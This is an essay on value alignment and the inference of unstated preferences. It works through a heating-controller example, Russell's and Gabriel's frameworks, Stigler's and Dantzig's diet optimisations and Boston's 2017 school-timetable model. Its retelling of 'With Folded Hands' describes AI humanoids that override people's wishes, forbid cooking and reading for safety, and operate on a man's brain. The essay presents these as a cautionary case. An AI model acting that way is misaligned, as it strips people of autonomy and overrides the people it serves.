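# Whether an AI can learn how people like to live: unstated preferences and the limits of inferring them

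## What people want beyond what they need, and why they do not say it

The goal a person gives an AI system seldom covers everything that person cares about. Researchers call the effort to close this gap value alignment. It aims to make machines act in line with what people want or value, beyond following the letter of their instructions. Much of this work concerns serious matters such as safety and fairness, but some of it concerns how people like to live, including what they eat, which road they take home and which chores they would rather do themselves. Most of these are preferences rather than needs, and people rarely think to mention them to a machine. Whether a machine can learn them anyway is partly a technical question and partly a question about what it means to want something.

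Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) is an early treatment of the problem. Underhill sells clumsy household robots in a small town. A rival firm arrives with sleek black machines, the humanoids, which follow one rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service, and they replace the police and the bank tellers. A humanoid directing traffic tells Underhill that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) lists some of the things the humanoids forbid next. Underhill's wife may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, and she may not read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Underhill learns that his lodger, Sledge,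 built the humanoids to protect mankind after a war destroyed his planet. The two men try to disable the machines' home world and fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge's brain, and he comes back cheerful, with no memory of his earlier life. Underhill rides home and sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

### Needs and ways of living

Stoddard reads the humanoids as a symbol of the planned economy, and the story supports that reading. Its household details also show something simpler, that the humanoids meet people's needs but take away their ways of living. A need is whatever someone must have to survive in reasonable health, such as food, warmth, sleep and safety. A way of living is a lasting pattern in how someone eats, travels, works, keeps house or spends time, which that person values for reasons beyond survival and health. Early in the story, Underhill fetches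 a hammer and nails and braces the sagging screen on his kitchen door. Nobody needs to mend his own screen door, and a humanoid would presumably do it better, but Underhill is whistling by the time he finishes.

People can strongly want things they do not need. Suppose Ruth, who is seventy, sleeps with her bedroom window open an inch, even in January. She has slept this way for forty years, pays a higher heating bill for it, and once turned down a flat because the bedroom window did not open. The open window is dispensable in the sense that she would come to no harm with it shut, but how strongly she wants it open has to be judged from what she gives up to have it.

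When a liking conflicts with a need, the liking should often yield. But this only concerns how much weight a liking deserves in a conflict, and on most nights the only drawback of Ruth's window is its effect on the gas bill.

### Why the preference goes unsaid

Suppose Ruth buys an automatic controller that runs the heating and can open and close the windows, and tells it to keep the bill down. She does not mention the bedroom. She may have left it out for any of several reasons, which call for different remedies.

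People may leave a preference unstated because they take it for granted. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, gave Quanta Magazine an example in 2020: anyone asked on the street what a self-driving car should do will say "collision avoidance". Nobody adds that the car should not brake so often that the passengers feel sick, or stop in the road to avoid a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Human drivers do not need to be told this, but Sadigh had often sat behind self-driving cars in San Francisco that made such mistakes.

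Or Ruth may find it hard to put into words. People can recognise a room that feels right without being able to say why. If someone pressed her, she might say "fresh air", which a controller could supply with a quiet fan and a closed window. Perhaps she likes the cold air on her face, or the sound of the street, and she may never have needed to work out which.

A preference may also go unstated because nobody asked about it. Ruth knows what she wants and could describe it, but the controller's set-up screen has boxes for temperatures and times of day and none for windows. The screen's designer decided in advance which preferences she could state. This seems the easiest case to fix, but someone has to think of the question, and each extra question uses up some of her patience.

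The remaining explanation is that Ruth may not have the preference yet. If she moves to a house with machine ventilation, she may have no view on whether it should run at night until she has lived with it for a month. She will probably answer if the controller asks, but her answer is unlikely to reflect an existing preference. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two decision experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. The experiments were not about life at home, and people who choose inconsistently may still have preferences, but the results are a reason to doubt that everyone has a complete and settled ranking to discover. A good enough method might find an unstated preference, but when no preference has formed yet, a system that presses for an answer may help to create one.

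### Objectives, rewards and two kinds of evidence

An objective is the goal a system receives, written as something it can measure and maximise or minimise. "Keep the bill down" might become "minimise the money spent on gas each month". The mathematician George Dantzig gave a computer an objective when he had it plan a diet.

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. Ruth's controller might score each hour by starting at zero and subtracting the cost of the gas and a penalty for each degree by which the sitting room falls below 19°C while she is in it. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training such systems, the machine tries different actions and learns to repeat those that raise its score. Under this rule, an open bedroom window counts only as lost heat. A designer could add a term for the window, and then another for whatever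 else the rule had missed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that there would always be more to add, because nobody can list every goal and exception and give each its correct weight, or even know what the right weights are.

If designers cannot write the preferences down, they need evidence of them. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences from revealed ones. Stated preferences are what people say they want, in conversation, surveys or instructions. Revealed preferences are what observers infer people want from their choices. Li traces the second idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, in work of 1948. The idea originally concerned shopping. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more. She could have had B, so she has revealed a preference for A over B. If on another day, at different prices, she buys B although A would have cost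 no more, no single fixed ranking can account for both choices. The method appeals to economists because they can build a theory of demand from purchases alone, without making claims about what goes on in the shopper's head.

That restraint disappears once somebody uses purchases to decide what would be good for her. A choice reveals a preference only among the available options, and Li lists other reasons people's behaviour departs from what they care about, including constraints in their surroundings and trade-offs against other values. Asking people what they prefer is not a safe substitute, because their answers can differ from what they do, a gap social scientists have studied since the 1930s.

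Value learning is any method by which a machine estimates what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective. Russell's version has three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. One way to infer preferences from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell began working on in 1998. It searches for a reward function that would explain a person's actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good actions.

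In Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, a two-armed robot watched a person lay a fork to the left of a plate. One demonstration did not show whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. New algorithms allowed the robot to learn the pattern after a few more demonstrations. More examples do not always resolve such ambiguity, and researchers have proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants.

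### Which of Ruth's wants should count

Even a perfect learning method would not settle what an AI should learn. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things a system might align with, and Li's discussion still relies on that distinction. Ruth's heating shows how much the six can differ.

A controller that follows her instructions turns the heating off until spring, since that gives the lowest bill. Gabriel, like Russell before him, compares this literalism to the story of King Midas. A controller that follows her intentions lowers the bill while keeping the house livable. That is much better, but it requires a lot of information that she did not give. It is also unclear whether her intention covers the window, since she was not thinking about it when she spoke.

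If Ruth opens the bedroom window every night and leaves the bedroom radiator on full, a controller that follows her revealed preferences will preserve both habits. But suppose she loves the cold air and leaves the radiator on only because she wrongly believes it costs nothing once the house is warm. Nothing in the record of her behavior distinguishes the preference from the mistake. Gabriel raises further objections: people choose things that harm them, their choices cover only situations they have met, and people who have had little may learn to want little. If Ruth grew up in a house her parents could not afford to heat, a low setting on her thermostat may reflect that history as much as her taste.

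Ruth's ideal preferences are those she would have if she were well informed and reasoned well. A controller that aimed to satisfy them would turn the radiator off at night and leave the window alone, and Ruth would probably be glad of the result. But somebody has to decide which of her choices to correct, and the record of her behaviour doesn't show which ones those are. A controller could act on a highly confident estimate and still correct the window instead of the radiator.

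Aligning a controller with a woman's interests means having it do what is best for her, whatever she prefers. If she is seventy and sleeps in a room at 12°C, the controller might judge that she should not, and close the window. The humanoids are an extreme case of this approach. They do not follow from Gabriel's category, however, because he counts autonomy and social relationships as part of well-being, alongside health and shelter, whereas the humanoids pursue only safety.

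The last candidate is values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. The system would then also consider people other than Ruth, such as a lodger who feels the cold or anyone her gas use affects. Gabriel favours this approach, in the form of principles that combine the other elements. He thinks the hard part is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

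That emphasis seems right for public decisions, but moral disagreement is rarely the obstacle for something as private as a bedroom window. There, the practical choice is between revealed preferences, which means copying what Ruth does, and ideal preferences, which means working out what she would do if she knew more. Either way, her interests and other people's claims set the outer limits.

### Detecting, checking and acting

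Whether an AI can learn how people like to live is therefore three separate questions, and a system that succeeds at one can still fail at another.

An AI can detect a preference only if the preference leaves a trace that the system can pick up, in behaviour, in the surroundings or in an answer to a question. With a sensor on the window, Ruth's controller could detect when the window is open, but with only a gas meter it could not distinguish an open window from a draughty house.

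A system may find a pattern and misjudge what it means, as with the radiator. Russell and his collaborators studied a small model that shows why it matters whether the system can tell that it might be wrong. A robot, Robbie, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0, so booking without asking looks sensible. But if Robbie asks first, Harriet will refuse whenever the room is worth less than nothing to her. If every value in the range is equally likely, she accepts 60 per cent of the time, at an average worth of 30, which raises the expected value from 10 to 18. The researchers proved that in general the robot will choose to let her decide unless it is completely certain what she would do. A machine that is wrongly certain therefore has no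 reason to ask. The gain also depends on Harriet knowing what she wants, and people with unformed preferences do not. The example also leaves out the time and attention that answering would take.

An AI may know what someone wants and still not act on it. When a humanoid comes to Underhill's office to take over his business, he tells it that he would rather "run my own business", support his own family and take care of himself. The humanoid belongs to a single great brain that, it says, knows all that happens on many worlds, and it understands him easily. It replies that what he wants is impossible under the Prime Directive. A better method of inferring preferences would not have changed that answer, because the humanoids' objective gave his wish no weight.

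## The cheapest adequate diet

Stigler (1945), in *The Cost of Subsistence*, worked out how little a moderately active man weighing 154 pounds could spend on food and still be adequately nourished. He used a list of 77 foods and the National Research Council's recommended daily amounts of nine nutrients, counting calories as one. The man needed, for example, 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein and 75 milligrams of vitamin C a day. Stigler then looked for the cheapest combination of foods that supplied at least the recommended amount of each nutrient, without considering which foods the man liked.

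### The problem as a linear programme

Mathematicians now write Stigler's problem as a linear programme. The task is to choose quantities that make some total as small or as large as possible, where every total involved is a weighted sum:

Minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₇₇x₇₇

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for each nutrient i from 1 to 9,

and xⱼ ≥ 0 for each food j from 1 to 77.

Here xⱼ is the quantity of food j that the man eats, say in pounds a day, and cⱼ is its price per pound. The first line, the objective, is therefore his daily food bill. A pound of food j contains an amount aᵢⱼ of nutrient i, and bᵢ is the least he should get of that nutrient in a day. If nutrient 3 is calcium, the third inequality requires the calcium in everything he eats to total at least 0.8 grams. The last line requires the quantity of each food to be zero or more.

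"Linear" means that two pounds of flour cost twice as much as one and contain twice the protein, which is roughly true. Linearity would be a poor assumption about enjoyment, since few people enjoy a second pound of beans as much as the first, but the problem does not include enjoyment.

Stigler had no general method for solving it. By trial and error and by eliminating foods, he reached a diet costing $39.93 a year, or 10.9 cents a day, at 1939 prices. In 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards used the same data to test the simplex method, a general procedure for linear programmes that George Dantzig had recently proposed. Dantzig (1990) recalled in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 person-days on the calculation. The exact minimum was $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's figure.

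| Food, for one year | Stigler's diet | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb ($13.33) | 299.5 lb ($10.78) |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb ($16.80) | 378 lb ($22.29) |
| Cabbage | 111 lb ($4.11) | 111 lb ($4.10) |
| Spinach | 23 lb ($1.85) | 23 lb ($1.83) |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans ($3.84) | none |
| Beef liver | none | 2.6 lb ($0.69) |
| Total | $39.93 | $39.69 |

The man on Stigler's diet eats about a pound of flour and three-quarters of a pound of dried beans every day, with a little cabbage and spinach, and about one can of milk a week. The exact solution drops the milk, adds a little liver and raises the beans to more than a pound a day, which saves 24 cents a year. Most people would pay that much to keep the milk, but the objective includes only cost. Stigler's list of foods, which Topcu reprints, also had apples, bananas, canned salmon and roasting chicken, but neither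 diet includes any of them.

Stigler wrote of the result, "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." Garille and Gass (2001) quote this remark in *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* and say that his model represents the real situation faithfully but that its solution has a validity "close to zero". The first half of that verdict is too generous, because the model represents prices and nutrients faithfully but leaves out the other things people consider when deciding what to eat.

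Stigler also used the result to criticise the people who did recommend diets. In a footnote at the very end of his article, he remarked that tax-supported bureaucrats, for reasons best known to themselves, recommended low-cost diets that cost twice as much as his. Dantzig discovered this in 1947, when he asked a government home economist for nutritional data. She turned icy as soon as she understood why he wanted it, told him to read Stigler's article, and made him leave. Stigler was about right on the cost. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) compares his 10.9 cents a day with an official lowest-cost diet that cost between 17.8 and 22.8 cents a day at 1938 prices. But the official diets of the 1930s drew on a dozen food groups, including eggs, fruit and meat, and some of the extra money presumably went on making the food resemble ordinary meals.

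### Why the cheapest diet has so few foods

Any prices would have produced similar monotony, so the price of beans in 1939 doesn't explain it.

Suppose a diet meets the nine minimums using ten foods. Because ten quantities can vary and only nine nutrient totals must stay fixed, the man can always trade the foods against one another (a little more flour and cabbage, a little less milk, and so on) without changing any of the totals. If a trade raises the bill, the reverse trade lowers it. If it doesn't change the bill, he can trade in either direction. He can therefore keep trading, at no extra cost, until one food runs out and nine are left. So whatever the prices, there is always a cheapest diet with at most nine foods, which leaves out at least 68 of Stigler's 77.

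Later versions of the problem also produced diets with few foods. Bassi (1976) started with 117 foods and 16 nutritional requirements, and the cheapest diet contained seven foods. In *The Diet Problem Revisited*, Paul Smith (1961) minimised calories instead of cost because he thought Americans had more trouble with their weight than with their food bills. The best diet that met his eight requirements had four ingredients: 14 ounces of haddock, 40.3 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of cooked turnip tops and a little under half a cup of wheat germ. It supplied only 349 calories a day, because he was minimising calories and had set no minimum for them. Smith was being tongue-in-cheek, and suggested that hungry economists could add other foods up to 900 calories. He had also excluded some foods beforehand as unpalatable, and invited anyone who enjoyed watercress and barley to build their own model.

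Faster computers did not change how varied the diet was. In 1953, an IBM 701 took 12 minutes to solve Stigler's problem, and by 2000 an ordinary PC needed less than a second, according to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), a news release about Garille and Gass's work.

Variety is an omitted attribute here, meaning something people care about that is missing from the objective. It is hard to add because it depends on everything a person eats during the month, while price and protein content can be listed for each food. A single number for beans therefore can't account for people getting tired of them.

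### Dantzig's supper

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to California to work for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a computer plan his meals. He limited himself to under 1,500 calories a day and put data for more than 500 foods onto punched cards. He was not trying to save money, so he needed a new objective. He thought the trouble with diets was constant hunger, so he wanted the computer to maximise the feeling of being full. Food tables do not list fullness, so he scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water. His colleague Ray Fulkerson asked whether he was crazy, pointing out that in their line of work other people had to follow the optimal plan.

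Dantzig told his wife, Anne, to cook whatever the computer prescribed, starting that evening. She found most of the first menu "a bit weird but conceivable", but it also included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source had listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it from the list.

The second menu looked plausible apart from 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tested how many he could manage at breakfast, starting with four in a cup of hot water, and spat it out because it was pure brine. He set a limit of three cubes a day. By his account, this was how upper bounds on variables first came into linear programming. The third menu included two pounds of bran. Anne doubted that he would live to reach the hospital if he ate that much and restricted him to a couple of cupfuls, so he added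 a limit on bran.

On the fourth day the menu was almost the same, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses had replaced the bran. Dantzig mentions no limit on molasses, because Anne then ended the experiment. She had been studying the menus and thought there were some good ideas in them. She put him on a diet she devised herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

Only the vinegar came from a mistake in the data. Vinegar is nearly all water, so a correct entry would have given it a score close to zero, and the computer would probably not have chosen it, even without a limit on how much people will drink. Bouillon cubes, bran and molasses really do contain a lot of dry matter. Even with correct figures for them, the menus would have been inedible, because Dantzig had not specified how much of each a person could stand.

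Dry weight was also a rough substitute for fullness. Salt adds dry weight without being filling, so a better measure might have excluded the bouillon, though it might not have excluded the bran, which is filling. Paul Smith noted that a diet problem with only minimum requirements has no finite answer when the aim is to maximise, because the dieter can always eat more unless someone adds a limit on capacity. Dantzig had a calorie limit, but it still allowed 200 bouillon cubes.

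Dantzig asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, when too much of it is surely dangerous. The doctor replied that none was necessary, since most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The requirements were written for people who would taste their food, so they listed the nutrients those people might lack and left out limits on amounts they would never eat. Sadigh described the same kind of omission with self-driving cars.

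Limits on salt and bran are strictly matters of health, but Dantzig's disgust at the brine protected him, and the official requirements had implicitly relied on that disgust. Tastes sometimes serve as safety rules, so a designer who removes them as mere preferences may also remove a precaution.

Each of Dantzig's repairs limited one food but not the next food that offered nearly the same advantages. Molasses replaced bran because, as Dantzig says, their nutritional contents were apparently much alike. In general, an optimiser can push whatever its objective leaves out to extreme values, and limiting one quantity leaves the others free. With enough suppers, Dantzig could have capped all 500 foods, which would have stopped the menus being dangerous without making them good. The method also depended on someone noticing each problem. Nobody could overlook 200 bouillon cubes, but if the menu had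 left out a dish Dantzig looked forward to on Sundays, Anne might have accepted it as a bit weird but conceivable.

### What palatability costs

A more systematic approach is to write down the tastes before solving the problem. Locks did this for a moderately active man aged 23 to 50, using 392 foods sold in supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma, in January 1976. He set lower and upper limits on nearly every nutrient, partly because some are toxic in excess, and then solved the problem twice.

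The first version ignored taste, except that it capped each food at 90 servings a month, or one per meal. The cheapest diet had 20 foods and cost $15.55 a month, about 52 cents a day. It was more varied than Stigler's, but the man would eat white sugar and brown sugar at every meal, and chocolate snaps and vanilla wafers at nearly every one. Calories are expensive relative to the other requirements, and sugar is a cheap source of them.

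For the second version, Locks added two sorts of rule. The first limited how often each of the 392 foods could appear, based on what dietitians call its separation rating, the smallest number of meals that should pass before the food is served again. With 90 meals in a month, a food with a rating of r can appear at most 90 ÷ (r + 1) times, so a rating of 8 allows ten servings. The second sort was a set of 12 conditions on the diet as a whole. Five set minimums, such as 60 servings of milk and 30 of fresh fruit or juice, and five set maximums, such as four candy bars and ten non-fruit desserts. The remaining two required a serving of milk with every serving of breakfast cereal and one of tartar sauce with every serving of fish. Each condition can be written as a linear inequality. For example, the milk and cereal condition is that servings of milk minus servings of cereal must be at least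 zero.

The new diet had 68 foods and cost $34.51 a month, or $1.15 a day. By Locks's estimate, palatability added 63 cents a day, more than doubling the bill. He calls this added cost the "Stigler gap", a term he took from the economist Victor Smith.

The limits produced the variety. The computer chose as much of each bargain as it could before moving on to the next, and 56 of the 68 foods reached their maximum. It included only the minimum 60 servings each of milk and meat. The fruit rule allowed juice, so 22 of the 30 servings are juice and the rest are bananas. Two nutritional consultants thought the diet relatively good, and it is plainly better than flour and beans. But if the fruit rule was meant to reflect a wish to eat fruit, the diet mostly fails to satisfy it.

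The 63 cents is therefore the cost of following a particular set of rules in one Oklahoma town in one month. Locks says the limits and separation ratings are somewhat arbitrary. No one asked a man in Stillwater whether he would pay 63 cents a day for this variety or would rather have fewer foods and a decent steak. The figure is still evidence that catering to ordinary tastes adds more than a trivial amount to the cost of a diet. Older figures suggest the same. In 1933, the home economists Hazel Stiebeling and Medora Ward priced a basic adequate diet for a moderately active man at 16.9 cents a day, and a liberal one, with some leeway for personal tastes, at 50.8 cents.

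### Taking tastes from what people eat

Victor Smith used records of what families bought, which amounts to using revealed preferences, instead of relying on dietitians' rules. He modelled diets for a couple and their 18-year-old daughter at May 1955 prices in Lansing, Michigan. By Locks's account, Smith's smallest model accounted only for nutrition and produced a diet of six foods, including ham butts, margarine and enriched flour, at 33.6 cents per person per day. He then added five cooking aids, among them baking powder, vinegar and mustard. People do not buy these for their nutrients, so a programme that minimises the cost of nutrients leaves them out, although a family can make rather little from flour without baking powder.

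Smith's largest model set a minimum quantity for each of the 41 foods that at least 90 per cent of the families in the expenditure survey had eaten. A computer then minimised the cost of the whole diet. The resulting diet had 62 foods and cost 52.3 cents per person per day, about 56 per cent more than the six-food diet. The method is attractive because the survey already showed which foods an ordinary kitchen in Lansing contained, so nobody had to explain what they liked or even think about it.

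But a 90 per cent rule identifies only what nearly everyone shares. A food that 85 per cent of families ate received no guaranteed place, however much they would have missed it, and neither did a dish that one household in twenty cooked every Friday. If a family's religion forbade pork, its neighbours' habits were no guide to what it would eat. The survey could show a common pattern of eating, but learning how one family lived would have required a record of that family.

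Both Locks and Smith minimised cost and treated tastes as constraints. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence*, a 1979 paper by Joseph Balintfy, instead maximises total enjoyment within a budget and a set of dietary requirements. It treats a person's enjoyment of a food as depending on how often and how much of it they eat, and estimates that relationship from psychological measurements or economic data. A fourth helping of beans in a week can then count for less than the first, which a linear score cannot express, so the method needs no separate rule for variety. The paper uses this method to define a decent food budget as the one at which the marginal utility of calories reaches zero, which is roughly the point where a person no longer has to eat things just for the calories.

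Other planners had the computer choose recipes instead of individual foods. *Recipe-based diet-planning modelling system* describes a 1992 model by Leung and colleagues that assembled cheap weekly menus for a family of four from 217 recipes popular in Hawaii. This seems a sensible way to recover unstated preferences. Popular recipes already reflect cooks' habits, such as combining baking powder with flour and not serving hundreds of bouillon cubes, and the programmer doesn't need to know the reasons for them.

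The US Department of Agriculture's Thrifty Food Plan, the basis for the maximum benefit in SNAP (formerly food stamps), applies the idea of learning from habits on a national scale. The 2021 edition uses an optimisation model to find a basket of foods that differs as little as possible from what people currently eat, while meeting dietary guidelines and staying within a cost limit. Because the model minimises change rather than cost, it doesn't choose a basket of mostly flour and beans. Current habits also determine which changes count as large. If people eat a lot of bread and hardly any lentils, a basket that swaps one for the other scores badly even if it is nutritious and cheap.

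There is a good case for keeping a food plan close to what people already eat. A plan saves no money if poor families cannot bear to follow it, and nutritious, inexpensive foods often go uneaten because they are too far from what people are used to. The objection is that eating habits reflect what people could afford as well as what they like. If a mother seldom buys fresh fruit because it costs too much, a survey records that her family eats little fruit. A model that stays close to the survey then includes little fruit beyond what the guidelines require. A benefit based on that plan leaves her about as short of fruit money as before, and the next survey finds her family eating much the same. The model has no data showing that she would have liked more fruit. She may even have stopped wanting it, which philosophers would call an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk to fit what was available.

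If families who earn a little more buy far more fruit at the same prices, lack of money is probably part of the reason poorer families buy less. But the two groups may also differ in upbringing, kitchens and free time, so the comparison cannot show what any particular family would choose with more money.

Poverty doesn't fully explain what people eat either. Victor Smith later worked with Cecilia Florencio on undernourished families in Colombia, who spent little on food and got fewer nutrients per peso than they could have. Some may not have known which foods were the best value, while others may have known but wanted a decent meal anyway, and both groups' shopping lists would look the same.

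## Boston's school start times, 2017

Before changing its schools' hours, Boston Public Schools surveyed thousands of parents and staff about which start times they liked, whereas the diet planners had guessed at people's tastes or taken them from shopping records. The district also held public meetings about what a good timetable should achieve. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then built an optimisation model around the district's goals, and it produced a timetable that met them much better than the old one. Protests led the district to abandon the new timetable about two weeks after approving it.

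### Fewer buses

Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* puts Boston's school transport costs in 2017 at around $2,000 per pupil per year, the highest in the country. Parents could choose from about ten schools, so some schools drew children from more than 20 postcodes. Another 5,000 or so pupils needed door-to-door transport because of special needs. Ten employees spent thousands of hours drawing the routes by hand. The district held a public competition for a better way to set both routes and start times, and a team from MIT won.

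A Boston bus carries children for one school at a time, but after dropping them off it can collect children for another school that starts later. The number of buses needed therefore depends on how well the runs for different schools fit together. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a program that assigned each child to a stop within an allowed walking distance, then joined the stops into runs that kept every ride below a time limit. It made several such plans for each school, some with few buses on long runs and others with more buses on shorter ones. It then picked one plan per school to keep the total number of buses in the district as low as possible, and gave each bus its itinerary. A plan that uses more buses than one school needs can still reduce the city's total, because a bus on a short run is free sooner. In simulated districts, choosing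 from two plans per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by about 20 per cent.

The program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the hand-drawn ones. The district cut only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes.

The district kept the new routes. They may have caused so little trouble partly because the people who had drawn the old ones already knew what could go wrong. Route Fifty mentions pupils who needed the same driver every year and pupils who had to ride separate buses because they had been in fights. Staff also continued to adjust the computer's routes by hand. Nobody had comparable experience with start times, because most schools had kept the same ones since 1990.

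### How the model chose start times

The 1990 policy put schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and required the groups to rotate every five years. The district never enforced the rotation. To choose new times, Bertsimas and colleagues gave every possible timetable a cost and looked for a timetable with a low one. In simplified form, the cost is

w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

where each C measures how badly the timetable does on one objective and each w is the weight officials give to that objective. Some objectives concern one school at a time. A high school that starts at 7:30, for instance, can add a penalty for every pupil who has to be there before 8:00. Bus costs concern pairs of schools, because a bus has to finish at one in time to begin collecting for the other. There are far too many timetables to check, so the program started with one, improved the times of a few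 randomly chosen schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this until it found no further improvement.

Four main objectives came out of the district's consultations:

- have as many high-school pupils as possible start after 8:00, because puberty shifts the body clock and early starts cost teenagers sleep
- have as few primary-school pupils as possible finish after 4:00
- give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils
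- save money on buses and spend it in classrooms

The district also wanted the benefits to be fair across different groups of pupils.

Most of these objectives match what people had said in public. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee that November, lists six themes from the community conversations. People disliked finishes after 4:00 and objected to favouritism between schools. They wanted later high-school starts, savings to go to classrooms, priority for pupils with specific needs, and more childcare before and after school. Childcare was the only theme missing from the objectives, although it bears most directly on how a family would cope with new hours.

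The survey had less influence. Parents and staff scored every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least favourite as 0. They then averaged the answers by school, counting parents twice as much as staff, and weighted the schools by enrolment to give any timetable a single preference score.

Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but if every school started then, a bus could not serve three schools in a morning. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that each extra point of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Parents also disagreed within schools. At one large primary school where 76 parents answered, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. The district decided that an average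 of such answers meant little and moved to the broader objectives, although the model did use a preference score for schools with many special-needs pupils. Officials told the Committee that one parent had suggested they "take the parental preference piece largely off the table".

### December 2017

On 6 December, before the public had seen any school's new hours, the School Committee voted unanimously for a policy that required future timetables to optimise these criteria. The next morning, a post on the local site Universal Hub, *Many Boston high-school students will get to sleep in a bit later* (adamg, 2017), reported that members of the MIT team were supposed to work overnight to prepare the schedules for release.

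Under the new timetable, the share of high-school pupils starting at 8:00 or later would rise from 26 to 94 per cent, and the share of primary-school pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33 to 15 per cent. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later paper on the project, puts the additional saving at $12 million a year. It also reports that 85 per cent of schools would have had a new start time, with a median change of an hour.

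*Boston starts at 7:15 am, so teens can sleep in* (Jacobs, 2017) reports that more than three dozen primary and combined primary and middle schools would start at 7:15 or 7:30, and that parents complained they would have to wake small children at 5:30 or 6:00. The law professor Ellen Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that some families faced a change in school start time from 9:30 to 7:15. Families with children of different ages might have to manage three bus schedules. Parents of teenagers objected too, because a later finish would interfere with jobs and activities after school.

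More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the schedule, and about 80 testified against it. Parents at a School Committee meeting carried signs that read "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". On 22 December the district decided not to go ahead with the schedule.

### What the survey could not show

The survey asked respondents "How do you feel about the following start times" for themselves or their child. The question was about the times themselves, but in December families faced a change from one time to another. Suppose a mother whose son starts at 9:30 scores that time 7 and 7:15 a 2. She may dislike early mornings, or she may work until five and have nobody to collect him at 1:30 if he starts at 7:15. Her scores would be the same in either case.

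People can also prefer another start time and still not want the schedule to change. At one Boston primary school that started at 7:30, only 17 per cent of parents named 7:30 as their favourite time. But some of the other 83 per cent had presumably arranged their shifts, or a grandmother's help, around 7:30, and may not have wanted a new timetable the following September.

Families had told the district about work and childcare in comments. One parent wanted school to end late "so I can work until 5", because the after-school options were poor. A teacher who relied on her school starting later than her own children's wrote "please don't change us!" These remarks reached the School Committee on a slide. But officials had not shown families a particular new start time and asked how it would affect their jobs, childcare and evenings. They could hardly have done so in 2016, when no new timetable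 existed, and the Committee voted before one did.

The survey also had lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, where the answers may have mattered most. Bertsimas and colleagues say it was unclear whether households with different incomes wanted different times because of their work schedules.

Boston's plan therefore left out people's attachment to their existing routines, though the mathematics could have accounted for it. The technical appendix to *From School Buses to Start Times* lists "limiting change from the current bell times" among the possibilities the researchers explored with the district, and describes doing so by adding a penalty whenever a school's new time differs from its current one. But limiting change was not among the four main objectives, and since 85 per cent of schools would have changed times, it can't have had much weight in the final plan.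 Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab points out in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018) that the researchers could also have ruled out extreme cases, such as schools that would finish at 1:30.

To add the penalty, someone would have had to decide how it should grow with the size of the change. A simple version multiplies the number of pupils at a school by the number of minutes its start time moves. Moving one school by 135 minutes, from 9:30 to 7:15, then adds the same penalty as moving nine schools of the same size by 15 minutes each. If the designer squares the minutes first, the one large move adds nine times the penalty of the nine small ones together. The second version seems closer to how changes affect families, since most people can adjust to 15 minutes. But the disruption probably jumps when a new time conflicts with a work shift or a childminder's hours,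 and that point differs from one family to the next, so the district could have learned it only from the families.

The model also left out parents' expenses, such as new childcare bills, though it counted the district's savings on buses. In Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later*, Deb Putnam, who coordinated a campaign for later starts in Boston, describes how the plan looked to the community: "You're reducing the bus budget by making me pay for daycare."

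### Popular times and poor process

Ito first sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article blaming the city's political process. Then he met the MIT team, who showed him a photograph of the protest. Nearly everyone in it was white, though only about 15 per cent of families in the school system were. He came to see the dispute largely as a conflict over who gets the popular start times. Families who stood to lose them marched on City Hall, while those who would have benefited from the change probably paid less attention.

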